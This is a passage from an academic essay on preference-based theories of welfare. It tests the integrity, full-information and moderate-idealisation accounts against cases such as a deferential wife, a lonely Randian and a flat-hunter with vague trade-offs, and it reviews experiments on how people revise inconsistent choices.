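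Philosophers call such preferences adaptive because people form them by adjusting to their circumstances. The deferential wife is a hard case for preferentialists because her preferences are consistent and she gets nearly everything she wants, yet many people doubt that her life is going well for her.

### Preferences that fit a narrow life

On the integrity account, we remove preferences only where they contradict each other, so we leave hers as they are. Suppose, though, that she is a little less settled than in Hill's version. While her sister is visiting, she would rather take an evening class in bookkeeping than stay at home, but once her sister has left, she would rather stay at home. Her wish to defer to her husband supports staying at home and seven other preferences, about such things as clothes, guests and holidays. Her preference for the class is linked only to her liking for figures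 and to an old school friend who teaches there. Removing the preference for the class breaks fewer links, so we remove it and conclude that she is better off at home.

But she may have had little chance to form more links. If she had taken the class at 20, she might by now have a job, colleagues and savings of her own, and her liking for figures would support her preferences about all of them. People build other preferences around those they can act on, so the number of links partly reflects what other people have let them do. The integrity account is therefore least reliable for people who have had the fewest opportunities.

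A defender can reply that her core contains more than deference. Noggle includes self-esteem and achievement among the desires that are probably built into everyone, and the class might satisfy both. This reply helps if she secretly feels useless at home, but not if she is like the woman Hill describes, who is already proud of how well she serves her family.

Noggle has another reply. He uses "well-being" as a semi-technical term for how a life goes from the person's own point of view, and he leaves open whether a person's good also has an objective part. So he can accept that the wife has high well-being in this sense and still think that something has gone badly wrong. This position is consistent, but a government that measured only the subjective part would have no reason to look for the problem.

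Full information may not do much better. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Anita Superson argues that tests requiring full information and freedom from psychosis don't exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires. The wife in Hill's example already knows that women are as able as men. If she also learned that her husband would respect her more for having opinions, she might form some to please him.

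The full-information account handles one kind of adaptation well. Suppose a villager has stopped wanting to go to school because there is no school. Sidgwick asked what a person would desire if he supposed he could get it, and supposing this may well revive her old wish. But the deferential wife can already take the class, so the supposition adds nothing in her case. Brandt's therapy might help if she defers only because her parents praised her whenever she gave way, since repeatedly recalling that they are no longer watching could weaken the habit. But the therapy could also leave her as deferential as before.

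Susan Babbitt argued in 1993 that such a woman lacks something that statements of fact cannot teach her. She may need to experience other people treating her as someone whose interests matter, and this would change her sense of who she is. The more demanding versions of the full-information account can include that experience, and her informed self would then probably want the class. But this result depends on changing her deepest concerns, so she could ask why the wishes of such a different woman should count. It would also be hard to persuade her that her informed self would disagree with her because, as Noggle points out, someone who holds a core value will normally expect an ideal observer to hold it too.

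Superson adds a Kantian condition to the informed-desire tests, which is that a woman who appreciates her equal worth would find it irrational to adopt deformed desires. If the wife already believes that she is worth as much as her husband, a preferentialist can accept this addition, because one of her own convictions counts against her deference. If she doesn't believe it, the correction relies on a standard that she doesn't hold. Superson might reply that the wife's equal worth is a fact that any fully informed person would know. But if full information includes moral facts, it is unclear why it shouldn't also include facts about what is good for her, and then her preferences would no longer determine what is good for her.

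According to Sperry's *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), Superson also holds that deformed desires can't be a woman's own. But the wife's deference is more her own than anything else she wants if we judge by its links. We can't tell whether a desire is someone's own from its origin alone, because a violinist whose parents bullied her into practising may now love music as truly as anyone. We also can't tell this by counting links if the upbringing that made the wife deferential also kept her from forming other attachments.

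Sperry objects that Superson's judgements about such women require more knowledge than an observer has, and distinguishes six ways a choice can relate to a deformed desire. A woman who moves to another city for her husband's job may be deferring to him, may have agreed to take turns with him, or may be unable to pay the rent alone. An economist who sees only the move can't tell these cases apart, and the same lack of evidence would make his centrality scores unreliable.

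The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* raises the further question of whether satisfying women's deformed desires contributes to their oppression. Suppose a tax rule rewards couples in which one partner stays at home. The rule may give the deferential wife what she wants but make it harder for her daughters to live differently. The effect on her daughters would be a good reason to oppose the rule even if it raised the wife's own welfare, so someone could reject the rule without deciding which theory of welfare is right.

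### When two core commitments conflict

Rosati put the case of Randy, the lonely follower of Ayn Rand, to Noggle at a conference in 1996. The case is difficult for Noggle's theory because Randy has organised his life around his creed, but living by it seems to make him worse off. Noggle answers that the craving for friendship is Randy's own, so Randy has two core values that he cannot satisfy together. This may be tragic, but it is no objection to the theory, because there is no guarantee that all good things are compatible.

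If Randy relies on the rest of his core to settle the conflict, as Noggle advises, he will try to keep as many of his values as he coherently can. Suppose he has six core commitments of equal weight: independence, hard work, thinking for himself, never doing favours, friendship, and closeness to his family. His rule against favours conflicts with friendship and closeness to his family. If he gives up those two, he keeps four commitments, but if he gives up only the rule, he keeps five. This seems like good advice, and it doesn't require anyone to judge that friendship is better than selfishness.

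The result changes if Randy values independence, hard work and thinking for himself only as parts of Rand's philosophy. If he abandoned the rule against favours, he would then lose all four commitments and keep only two others. So we need to know whether he would still want to work hard if he stopped thinking that favours were shameful.

The result can also depend on whether we settle his conflicts together or one at a time. Suppose his sister asks him to help her move house, and a colleague asks for a lift to the airport. If we compare only the two sides of each conflict, and his creed has more links than his friendships, we will count him as better off refusing each time. After a hundred such requests, we would have recommended that he refuse them all, which would leave him with no friends. If we compared whole lives instead, we might reach the opposite conclusion.

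The full-information account handles Randy's case better than the deferential wife's because Randy lacks important information, as his puzzlement that people find him rude shows. If he learned how he sounds to his family, he might discover that he could keep most of his principles and still have friends. But if he still wanted two incompatible things after learning everything, his informed self would have to weigh them, and the account gives no method for doing so.

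Noggle's answer works because Randy craves friendship. If Randy only felt vaguely low, without that craving, Noggle would have to appeal to a desire he thinks is built into everyone, such as the desire for love. A preferentialist can claim that everyone has such a desire, because the claim is empirical. But the preferentialist then needs evidence that Randy has it, and can't infer this just from the fact that most of us would be miserable in his place.

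### Core commitments that rest on a mistake

Suppose a woman has spent 20 years campaigning to free her brother, who is in prison for murder. She believes he is innocent, but he is guilty. She sometimes longs to move to the coast, but the campaign supports nine other preferences, including those for a flat near the prison, a job with short hours and a group of friends who write petitions with her. If we counted the links between her preferences before correcting her belief, we would remove her preference for moving.

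With full information, she would know that her brother was guilty and would presumably stop campaigning, though she might still visit him. The integrity account can reach the same result if she campaigns because she wants innocent people to go free. Her preference for campaigning then depends on this more general preference and the false belief that he is innocent. Grüne-Yanoff admits the facts needed to derive one preference from another, so his version allows us to correct her preference. If she would campaign for her brother whether or not he was guilty, learning the truth would change nothing, which also seems right.

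Moderate idealisation has more trouble, because it lets us correct only peripheral beliefs, and her whole life depends on this one. Noggle can say that integrity is a matter of degree, and that she would still recognise herself after learning the truth. A clearer solution would be to correct every factual belief, however central, and hold only her core desires fixed. She would keep her love for her brother and her concern for justice, and lose only the campaign. This would do more damage to a monk if his religion is false, because his desire to serve God might not survive the correction. We would then have to decide whether to protect his desire or correct the belief behind it.

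Leaving a mistaken commitment in place doesn't always mean counting the person as well off. The campaigner wants the court to free an innocent man, and since her brother is guilty, no verdict in his case can satisfy that preference. A preferentialist can therefore say that her deepest preference remains unsatisfied, even without correcting it. But the mistake still distorts smaller decisions. If we keep the campaign in her web, another year of petitions will count in favour of the flat near the prison and against the coast.

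### Policies that change the preferences used to judge them

Moving a dish in a cafeteria changes little of what a person wants, but some policies change preferences more. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* points out that if people have a strong and unchanging taste for meat, policies to reduce meat consumption could lower welfare, leaving aside the environmental benefits. But it says tastes do change, giving attitudes to smoking and recycling as examples, and cites work by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes showing that taxes alter the social environment in which people form their preferences.

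A policy can change the preferences used to evaluate it, which is a problem for any account that measures policies against people's preferences. Suppose a city is considering closing its centre to cars. One resident drives, and her preference for driving supports five others, including those for a house in the suburbs and a weekly trip to a large supermarket. If the city closes the centre, within ten years she will have sold the car and moved closer in, and cycling will support six preferences. If the centre stays open, she will still be driving. Her present web of preferences favours keeping the cars, but the one she would have after a closure favours having removed them. Both are coherent, so coherence can't determine which one we should use.

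The opposite pattern would be just as awkward. She might come to hate traffic jams if the centre stayed open and hate the rain if it closed, and so regret either decision. A government that waited to see whether residents approved would learn that it should have chosen the other policy, whichever it chose.

The integrity account's best reply is to look for preferences that would remain in both webs. The resident drives because she wants to reach work on time, visit her mother and keep her children safe, and she would still want these things as a cyclist. If closing the centre added ten minutes to her commute, took twenty minutes off the trip to her mother's and made the streets much safer, these shared preferences might well favour the closure. They could count against it if her mother lived on the far side of the suburbs. Moderate idealisation supports the same approach, because driving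 is peripheral for most people, unlike their reasons for doing it.

The deeper the change, the weaker this reply becomes. Suppose a government moves nomadic herders into towns. The adults have built their lives around their animals, but their grandchildren may care about school and paid work and find herding unbearable. The two webs share little except the most general desires, for food, company and respect, and either life might satisfy those. Grüne-Yanoff's conservatism gives us a reason to protect the adults' commitments, since giving them up would be difficult and painful. That reason doesn't apply to children not yet born, who have no commitments to protect.

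An informed self could know what both lives were like. That would help the car driver if she overestimates how much she would miss her car. But a fully informed herder and his fully informed grandson may still disagree, because they start with different characters. To define welfare by what an informed self prefers, we have to say which character that self starts with, but the policy determines what character people will have.

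In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. Her main everyday example is having a first child. Before the birth, a woman can't know what it will be like to be this child's parent. She also can't use her present preferences to predict how much she will value it, because the experience may change them. Paul concludes that the woman can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much she would value it.

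The woman's ignorance makes it hard for her to discover what is good for her, but the full-information account can still define her welfare, because her informed self would not be ignorant. The change in her preferences is a harder problem. If her informed self has her present character, it may prefer a quiet life with her work. If it has the character she would have as a mother, it may be unable to imagine preferring anything to her child.

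The integrity account can often give an answer here even if she doesn't know what parenthood feels like. Many people who think about having a child already want one, and they connect the wish with their marriage, their parents and where they live, so the preference is well integrated before the birth. For a woman whose life centres on her work and who has never wanted children, the account favours remaining childless. If she had a child, though, the same procedure applied a few years later would put the child at the centre of her web. Paul suggests that such a woman can ask whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. The account can count that wish because it would belong to her present web, but it would probably have few links to the rest of the web.

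Noggle suggests that a person has some reason to care about a future self simply because it will be hers, even if she now rejects its values, so her present commitments don't automatically prevail over later ones. But she also has an interest in staying committed to what she values today, and Noggle doesn't say how to balance the two. Moderate idealisation, which keeps her present core fixed, takes only her interest in staying committed into account.

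### Concerns too vague to rank

Preferences can conflict even when nobody has shaped them and they involve no mistake. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes someone choosing between three flats:

- Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute.
- Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute.
- Flat E is large and a medium distance from nature, with a long commute.

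Suppose she compares flats two at a time and prefers the one with more advantages. She prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings, so her preferences form a loop. She knows exactly what she likes about each flat, but she has no settled view of how much commuting she would accept for a given amount of space.

Thoma calls such people fuzzy. Their individual desires can be vague too. Someone who wants a tasteful flat may see no relevant difference between two flats that differ by one ornate door handle. Yet in a long series of flats that each differ this slightly from the next, they may clearly prefer the last to the first. Attitudes to risk can also be unsettled. Savage made his two choices between gambles consistent by reversing the second, which made him more cautious. Another person could reverse the first instead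 and become bolder. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which change would better reflect someone's attitude to risk.

Not all these people are indifferent. Suppose Flat D's building has flats of every size from 40 to 100 square metres. The woman clearly prefers Flat C to the smallest and the largest to Flat C, but she can't decide between Flat C and a flat of 60 square metres. If she were exactly indifferent between those two, she would prefer a flat of 61 square metres to Flat C. But she may be just as undecided at 61, and at 65.

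The fallacy in Thoma's title is to infer what is already true of people from what they ought to do. Thoma grants that rational people have precise preferences, because otherwise an estate agent could charge them a fee for every change of mind. Preference purifiers conclude from this that an economist can precisely measure the welfare of a person whose preferences are vague. But her desires may be compatible with several precise rankings, and none of them is hers until she adopts it. Similarly, a club's obligation to elect a chairman doesn't mean that one of its members is already the chairman. If the person picks a ranking arbitrarily to avoid the fees, her underlying desires may remain as vague as before, and Thoma thinks her welfare may then remain indeterminate too.

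More information won't necessarily help her. She can know the length of each commute to the minute and still have no view about how many minutes a balcony is worth. A defender of the full-information account could suggest that she live in each flat for a month. She might discover that she minds the train much less than she expected, which would remove the loop. But if the month gave her a new attitude rather than revealing an old one, it wouldn't show which flat was better for her before she tried them.

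Thoma's argument challenges the integrity account more directly, because that account restores consistency by removing preferences. In her earlier article on anti-paternalist welfare economics, she argues that we should treat each of a person's inconsistent choices as a permissible way of combining their desires unless we have clear evidence of a mistake. If a flat-hunter sometimes prefers space and sometimes prefers a short commute, with centrality scores of 5.1 and 5.0, removing the less central one would treat a reasonable preference as an error.

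Defenders of the integrity account have a good reply to part of this. Thoma claims only that a person's attitudes *may* leave the ranking open, and links between preferences are facts about her attitudes that might settle it. We could give each preference a range of scores and remove the lower-scoring one only if the ranges don't overlap. This would settle the diner's conflict if her preference for going without pudding scored between 5 and 8 and her preference for eating it between 0 and 2, but not the flat-hunter's if the two preferences scored between 3 and 6 and between 4 and 7. The account would then rank some pairs that Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves unranked, and leave others open.

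Even exact scores would not tell us how much of one thing a person should give up for another. The flat-hunter's love of nature might be twice as central as her dislike of commuting, but this doesn't mean that a nearby wood is worth an extra hour on the train. Moderate idealisation has the same limitation, because correcting beliefs at the edge of the web can't settle a trade-off that the core doesn't settle. Noggle expects some indeterminacy.

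These gaps affect Grüne-Yanoff's rule that a soft paternalist should not intervene if no core preference bears on a choice. Thoma gives a reason to extend the rule to cases where core preferences bear on the choice but don't settle it. If someone who switches between two flats loses nothing by switching, pushing her to stick with one takes away some of her autonomy and does her no good. Thoma calls this overcorrection, and also warns that analysts who insist on a precise ranking may fill the gaps with their own values. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and some economists who correct choices between gambles assume that people would like to be neutral about risk. In both cases, people's own concerns may fit a different answer equally well.

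Policymakers can still have reason to influence someone's choice when there is a gap in her welfare ranking. Where neither fruit nor cake is better for the cafeteria's customers, other reasons could decide the order of the dishes, such as the cost of treating diabetes or the carbon emissions from the kitchen. Thoma accepts that policymakers may use such values to fill the gaps if they do so openly and under democratic control. They would then no longer measure welfare by people's own attitudes alone. They could instead leave the ranking incomplete and still make recommendations where people's interests are clear, as in Thoma's example of pension defaults.

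| Case | Full information | Integrity | Moderate idealisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deferential wife who sometimes wants an evening class | the class, if experience of independence would change what she wants | staying at home | staying at home, unless another core desire favours the class |
| Randy, who wants both his creed and friends | unclear, if he still wants both when informed | friends, if he can drop one rule and keep the rest of the creed | whichever fits better with the rest of his core |
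| The campaigner with a guilty brother | moving to the coast, if she would lose interest in the campaign | moving, if the campaign depends on his innocence | the campaign, if her belief is part of her core |
| The driver whose city may close its centre | depends on the character her informed self starts with | depends on the preferences that would survive in both webs | depends on what she wants driving for |
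| The flat-hunter with no settled trade-offs | no verdict, unless experience settles them | no verdict, unless one concern is clearly better integrated | no verdict |

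## What experiments show about reconstructing preferences

Someone like the flat-hunter might settle her preferences after learning more or being shown that they conflict. Experiments can help show how often this happens. Economists have given people missing information to see what they then choose, and have shown people their own inconsistent choices to see which ones they give up. Psychologists have asked what people regard as central to someone's identity. Each study approximates one step of the full-information account or the integrity account, but none carries out the whole integrity procedure.

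### Adding one missing fact

A compact fluorescent light bulb uses a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent bulb and saves its owner about $5 a year. Yet in 2010 American households had fluorescent bulbs in only 28 per cent of the sockets that could take them. People may have disliked the bulbs, not known about the savings, or not thought about the savings in the shop. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) tested these explanations by asking a representative sample of Americans to choose between the two kinds of bulb at a range of prices. They then told a randomly selected group about the energy costs, and everyone chose again.

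Before learning about the costs, participants were willing to pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb. The information raised this premium by $2.30 and the bulb's market share at ordinary prices by about 12 percentage points.

Allcott and Taubinsky use the informed choices as their measure of welfare. Woodford's *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* (2017) describes this as taking people's true preferences from an "ideal choice situation", which is close to the full-information account. Their measure depends on what they call the pure nudge assumption, which is that the information reaches everyone who lacked it, makes them pay full attention to energy costs and has no other effect. They say this assumption is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

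On this assumption, they estimate that the best subsidy for fluorescent bulbs is about $3, and that a ban on incandescent bulbs would do more harm than good. A simplified example shows why the two policies differ. Suppose the fluorescent bulb costs $2 more. Ann would pay only $1 extra for it now, but would pay $4 extra if she knew about the savings. Ben dislikes its light so much that he would pay $3 extra for an incandescent bulb even when informed. With a subsidy of $1.50, Ann switches and Ben keeps buying incandescent bulbs. She gains $3.50, or $2 after subtracting the cost to taxpayers. A ban also makes Ann $2 better off, but it makes Ben $5 worse off, because he pays $2 more for a bulb that he values $3 less. In the experiment, a large group of people, like Ben, still preferred incandescent bulbs after learning what those bulbs cost to run.

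The experiment shows what people want after learning one fact, which is much less than full information. A fluorescent bulb saves about $40 over its lifetime, yet learning this surprisingly raised what the average participant would pay for one by only $2.30. Many may have disliked the bulbs or not taken in what the savings would mean to them. Some may have disliked them only because they had never seen a good one.

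Allcott and Taubinsky also gave information to shoppers in a large home improvement store. It had no statistically significant effect there, and they could rule out an increase in market share of more than about 5 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. Shoppers may already have read about energy costs on the packaging or the shelves, or the busier setting may have weakened the effect. If the setting weakened it, the same fact affects people's choices less in a shop than on a screen, and an economist has to decide which setting reveals their informed preferences. This is a practical version of Velleman's objection that different presentations of the same facts can lead to different desires.

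Showing people more than one description of a choice doesn't obviously help. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, review two earlier experiments on a risky choice that researchers described in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risk fell between the shares who took it under each description alone. Seeing both may have made people less sensitive to the wording, or some people may just have followed one description and some the other. Neither experiment recorded how the same person chose under each description, so they can't show whether anyone's choices conflicted or whether anyone resolved such a conflict.

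### Arguments for and against Savage's axiom

Savage reversed one of his choices when he pictured his gambles as numbered tickets. He was following an axiom under which people should ignore any ticket that pays the same whichever option they take. Other people might find this reasoning less convincing than he did.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They asked people to choose between gambles of this kind, then gave them arguments for and against their choices. Few changed their choices. In a second experiment, participants read the arguments before choosing, and also rated them. Benjamin and colleagues report that participants found the arguments against Savage's axiom more compelling, but that most chose as the axiom requires in the problem that resembled Savage's.

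These people found arguments against the axiom convincing, yet most of them made choices that follow it, which makes it hard to use their considered preferences to measure their welfare. The low rate of revision in the first experiment also counts against the idea that people violate the axiom only because nobody has explained it to them. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two recent and larger studies by Humphrey and Kruse, which also found that violations persist after people have read Savage's arguments.

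People seem readier to accept transitivity. In 1969 Tversky found that undergraduates often chose intransitively but endorsed transitivity when he pointed this out. A year earlier, Kenneth MacCrimmon had discussed several principles of rational choice with business executives for about half an hour each. Most of their choices agreed with the principles either before the discussion or after it. But after half an hour with an expert on decisions, an executive may well guess which answers the expert prefers. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect, and it makes any experiment of this kind hard to interpret.

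### When people can give up either the rule or the choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this effect by having people choose the rules themselves. They ran their main experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. Subjects saw a set of abstract rules and decided, for each one, whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For example, the transitivity rule would give someone lottery A over lottery C if she had chosen A over B and B over C.
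2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules in such cases.
3. They saw each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

All three stages offered real money, with prizes of up to $30. To check whether subjects would accept any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that gives C to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites only about 10 per cent of the time. But they were no more likely to follow the rules they had accepted. They broke these in 30 per cent of cases and the rules they had declined in 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

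This produced 468 conflicts between subjects' choices and the standard rules they had accepted. Subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and changed nothing in 37 per cent. In the remaining 3 per cent they did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule. The results varied widely between rules.

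| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time from the same pair | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same choice when an option you rejected is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep the same choice when a part that both lotteries share is replaced | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
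| Keep the same choice when both lotteries are mixed with a third (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of exceeding any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The overall figure of 47 per cent depends partly on how many conflicts each rule produced. The last rule alone produced 194 conflicts. If we weight the six rules equally, subjects changed their choices in about 57 per cent of conflicts.

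The top row is closest to the case of the cafeteria customer, who takes fruit on one day and cake on another. It suggests that many people in his position would want to be consistent, but it doesn't show whether he would settle on fruit or cake, since either would satisfy the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they can't tell whether people generally become more cautious or bolder when they revise, because they selected the lotteries to provoke violations. A choice between two small lotteries is also unlikely to involve a craving, so people may find it easier to revise than a choice about cake.

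These results don't establish that subjects usually kept the more central preference, which would support the integrity account, because nobody measured how their preferences for the rules were connected with anything else they wanted. A preference for a rule is more general than a choice between lotteries, but it isn't necessarily more central. A student can find transitivity obviously right the first time she sees it, even if none of her other preferences depend on it.

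Some of the unresolved conflicts may reflect tiredness. Subjects left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise in line with a given rule and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33 to 65 per cent. An economist who treated every unresolved conflict as a considered rejection of the rule would probably be wrong about many of them.

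### How well the result holds up

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people that tested only the independence rule, which is closely related to Savage's axiom. When participants' choices conflicted with the rule, they changed their choices 31 per cent of the time, and they did so at the same rate when their choices conflicted with the opposite rule. So the revisions in favour of independence may show only that some people adjust their choices to whatever rule they are shown.

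Participants also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which psychologists use to measure how much people reflect before they answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and gave up the rule in 30 per cent. This is only a correlation, but it is not what we would expect if better reasoning led people to accept the rule. So defenders of the full-information account who define good reasoning to include independence can't assume that more reflective people would accept the rule.

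Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data for each rule separately, allowing for the fact that one person could contribute several conflicts. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit each rule with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically reliable for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about removing a rejected option. It was not reliable for the rule about choosing consistently from the same pair, but only 5 per cent of subjects had accepted that rule's opposite, so there was very little data for the comparison.

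They then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, using the rule about removing a rejected option. People who accepted the rule and then broke it changed their choices to fit it 21 per cent of the time on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference confirms the original result, but both rates were lower than in the laboratory, where the same measure gave 71 and 17 per cent. Of the online participants, 51 per cent accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12 per cent in the laboratory, so many of them may not have understood what they were accepting.

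People seldom revise their choices to fit independence, perhaps because they understand the rule and reject it, as the earlier experiments with arguments suggest. Or the rule, which involves mixtures of lotteries, may be too complicated for them to see how their choices break it. Bayle and colleagues find some support for both explanations. Only the second would give us a reason to correct someone's choices when measuring welfare. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people regard their violations as mistakes.

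### Becoming consistent without reaching the same answer twice

Benjamin and colleagues instead showed people two of their own choices side by side, without stating any rules. In their study, 596 students at Cornell University made hypothetical choices about how to invest for retirement. The same investments appeared in several forms. For instance, one screen might show a half chance of a further half chance of some income, and another might show a quarter chance of it. When a student chose differently on the two screens, the researchers asked whether the difference made sense. Students who thought it didn't could then change one of the choices. When a student's choices among several options formed a loop, the researchers also invited the student to rank those options.

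The researchers invited some of the students back two to four weeks later to repeat the task, and 237 came. Over the two sessions, these students' inconsistencies between screens fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible total, and their loops fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. When asked to reconsider two choices that conflicted, they revised the choices 46 per cent of the time. When asked about choices that already agreed, they changed them only 1.9 per cent of the time, so they were not simply changing their answers whenever asked.

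One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students' choices at a later stage of an investment depended on whether they had earlier been offered a safe sum instead. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the sum they passed up should make no difference. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Perhaps these students cared about what they had given up and, on reflection, saw no reason to stop.

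The researchers justify relying on the revised choices by appealing to idealised conditions of full deliberation, and cite Railton. But the students' explanations only partly support the idea that they were uncovering preferences they already had. They attributed 45.7 per cent of the revisions to a mistake, and another 38.4 per cent to answering the questions, which they said had changed what they wanted. The second explanation fits Infante and colleagues' view that Savage's revised preference may have been a new one. When students declined to rank options that formed a loop, their most common reason (45.6 per cent) was that they didn't know what they preferred. These students resemble Thoma's flat-hunter more than someone who has made a mistake.

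If the students had been uncovering settled preferences, their revised choices in one session should have closely matched those in the next. Before revision, 68.1 per cent of choices were the same in both sessions, and after revision 72.2 per cent were. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which might explain some of the differences. But among those who faced the same sums, the share of matching choices rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. The students removed most of their inconsistencies within each session, but more than a fifth of their final choices still differed from their final choices a few weeks earlier.

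This is a problem for any account that asks what someone would prefer after careful reflection, because the answer may change from one day to the next. The revisions may still have had some value, since the small rise in agreement is statistically reliable and students may have been close to indifferent about many of the choices that changed. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that random error in the choices fell by about 70 per cent, with no clear change in how much risk students would accept on average. To get this estimate, they assume that each student has an underlying attitude to risk that fits expected utility theory, which is one of the things critics of preference purification dispute.

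The procedure may also have encouraged students to be consistent. The screen told them they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers now think "and" would have been more neutral. The choices were also hypothetical, and the students, whose average age was 21, were a long way from retirement.

### Measuring centrality

In all these experiments, people chose which preference to give up, and nobody scored how well each preference fitted with the rest of what they wanted. The psychologists Stephanie Chen, Oleg Urminsky and Daniel Bartels came closer to measuring this in 2016, when they studied how people believe a person's features, such as her memories, moral qualities and personality traits, cause one another. People thought that changing a feature would disrupt someone's identity more if that feature was more central among these causes.

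This supports Noggle's suggestion that people can't imagine losing a core desire without imagining themselves as somebody else. It also suggests that a researcher could draw someone's web by asking her what depends on what. But the study concerned features of a person in general, whereas the integrity account needs links between preferences. It also relied on people's beliefs about the links, which may be wrong, like those of the man who thinks of himself as a novelist but never writes.

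One defence of the integrity account claims that central preferences are more stable. Researchers could test this by mapping the preferences of a group of people, interviewing the same people a year later, and checking whether the preferences with more links had changed less. They would have to map each person separately. Psychologists often infer the links in attitude networks from correlations across many people, but these correlations can be misleading about any one person. For example, people who favour cycle lanes may also tend to favour wind farms because both opinions are common in their city, even if no individual holds one opinion because of the other.

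### Judging what is central to somebody else

Research on what psychologists call the true self suggests that a planner who has no time to interview people would be mistaken to score their preferences by impression. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that when people judge which of someone else's desires belong to that person's true self, they tend to pick the ones they approve of.

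Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, illustrates this with three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra:

- Sandra craves heroin and wishes that she didn't. Most people think that the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers usually explain this by the fact that she rejects it.
- Sandra feels an aversion to heroin but wishes that she didn't, because her friends all use it. She now rejects the aversion, yet people tend to think that it is part of her true self.
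- Sandra is a student who longs to study one subject but believes on reflection that she should study another. Neither subject is better or worse than the other, and people tend to think that the longing is closer to her true self than her considered judgement is.

Knobe concludes that people respond to whether a desire is good, and that Sandra's endorsement of it matters little to them. This is a claim about how people judge, so it doesn't refute Frankfurt's theory of which desires are really someone's own. But it means our reactions to stories about addicts are poor evidence for that theory.

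The same bias could defeat the purpose of the integrity account. Suppose two assessors interview the diner who eats pudding only when it is by the till. One thinks of dessert as a vice and believes her wish to stay fit reflects who she really is, so he gives fitness 6 points for centrality and pudding 1. The other, a pastry cook, thinks she loves good food and has let magazines make her feel guilty about it, so he gives pudding 5 points and fitness 2. The procedure then removes her preference for pudding if it uses the first assessor's scores, and her preference for going without if it uses the second's. Each assessor has relied on his own values while believing that he was reporting hers, and a planner who did the same would be an old-fashioned paternalist without knowing it.

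The same doubt applies to philosophers' examples. Most readers probably agree that the diner's wish to stay fit is more truly her own than her craving, but they may think so because fitness is good for people. A better test would use a case in which readers disapprove of the preference with more links. One such case is a man whose friendships, holidays and daily routine all depend on playing poker for money, and who has an isolated impulse to put this month's winnings into a pension. If readers still think the impulse comes from his true self, they are not judging it by its links.

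The findings about the true self don't show that people would miscount the links between preferences if they counted carefully. A planner could therefore ask the diner what else she would stop wanting if she stopped caring about her fitness, and then ask the same about pudding. He could replace the names of her preferences with letters before anyone scored them, so that an assessor would see only that A supports six others and B supports one. Whoever drew up the list of preferences could still count fitness as six preferences and pudding as one. Two people with opposite views about dessert could draw it up separately, which would at least show how much the result depended on who drew up the list.
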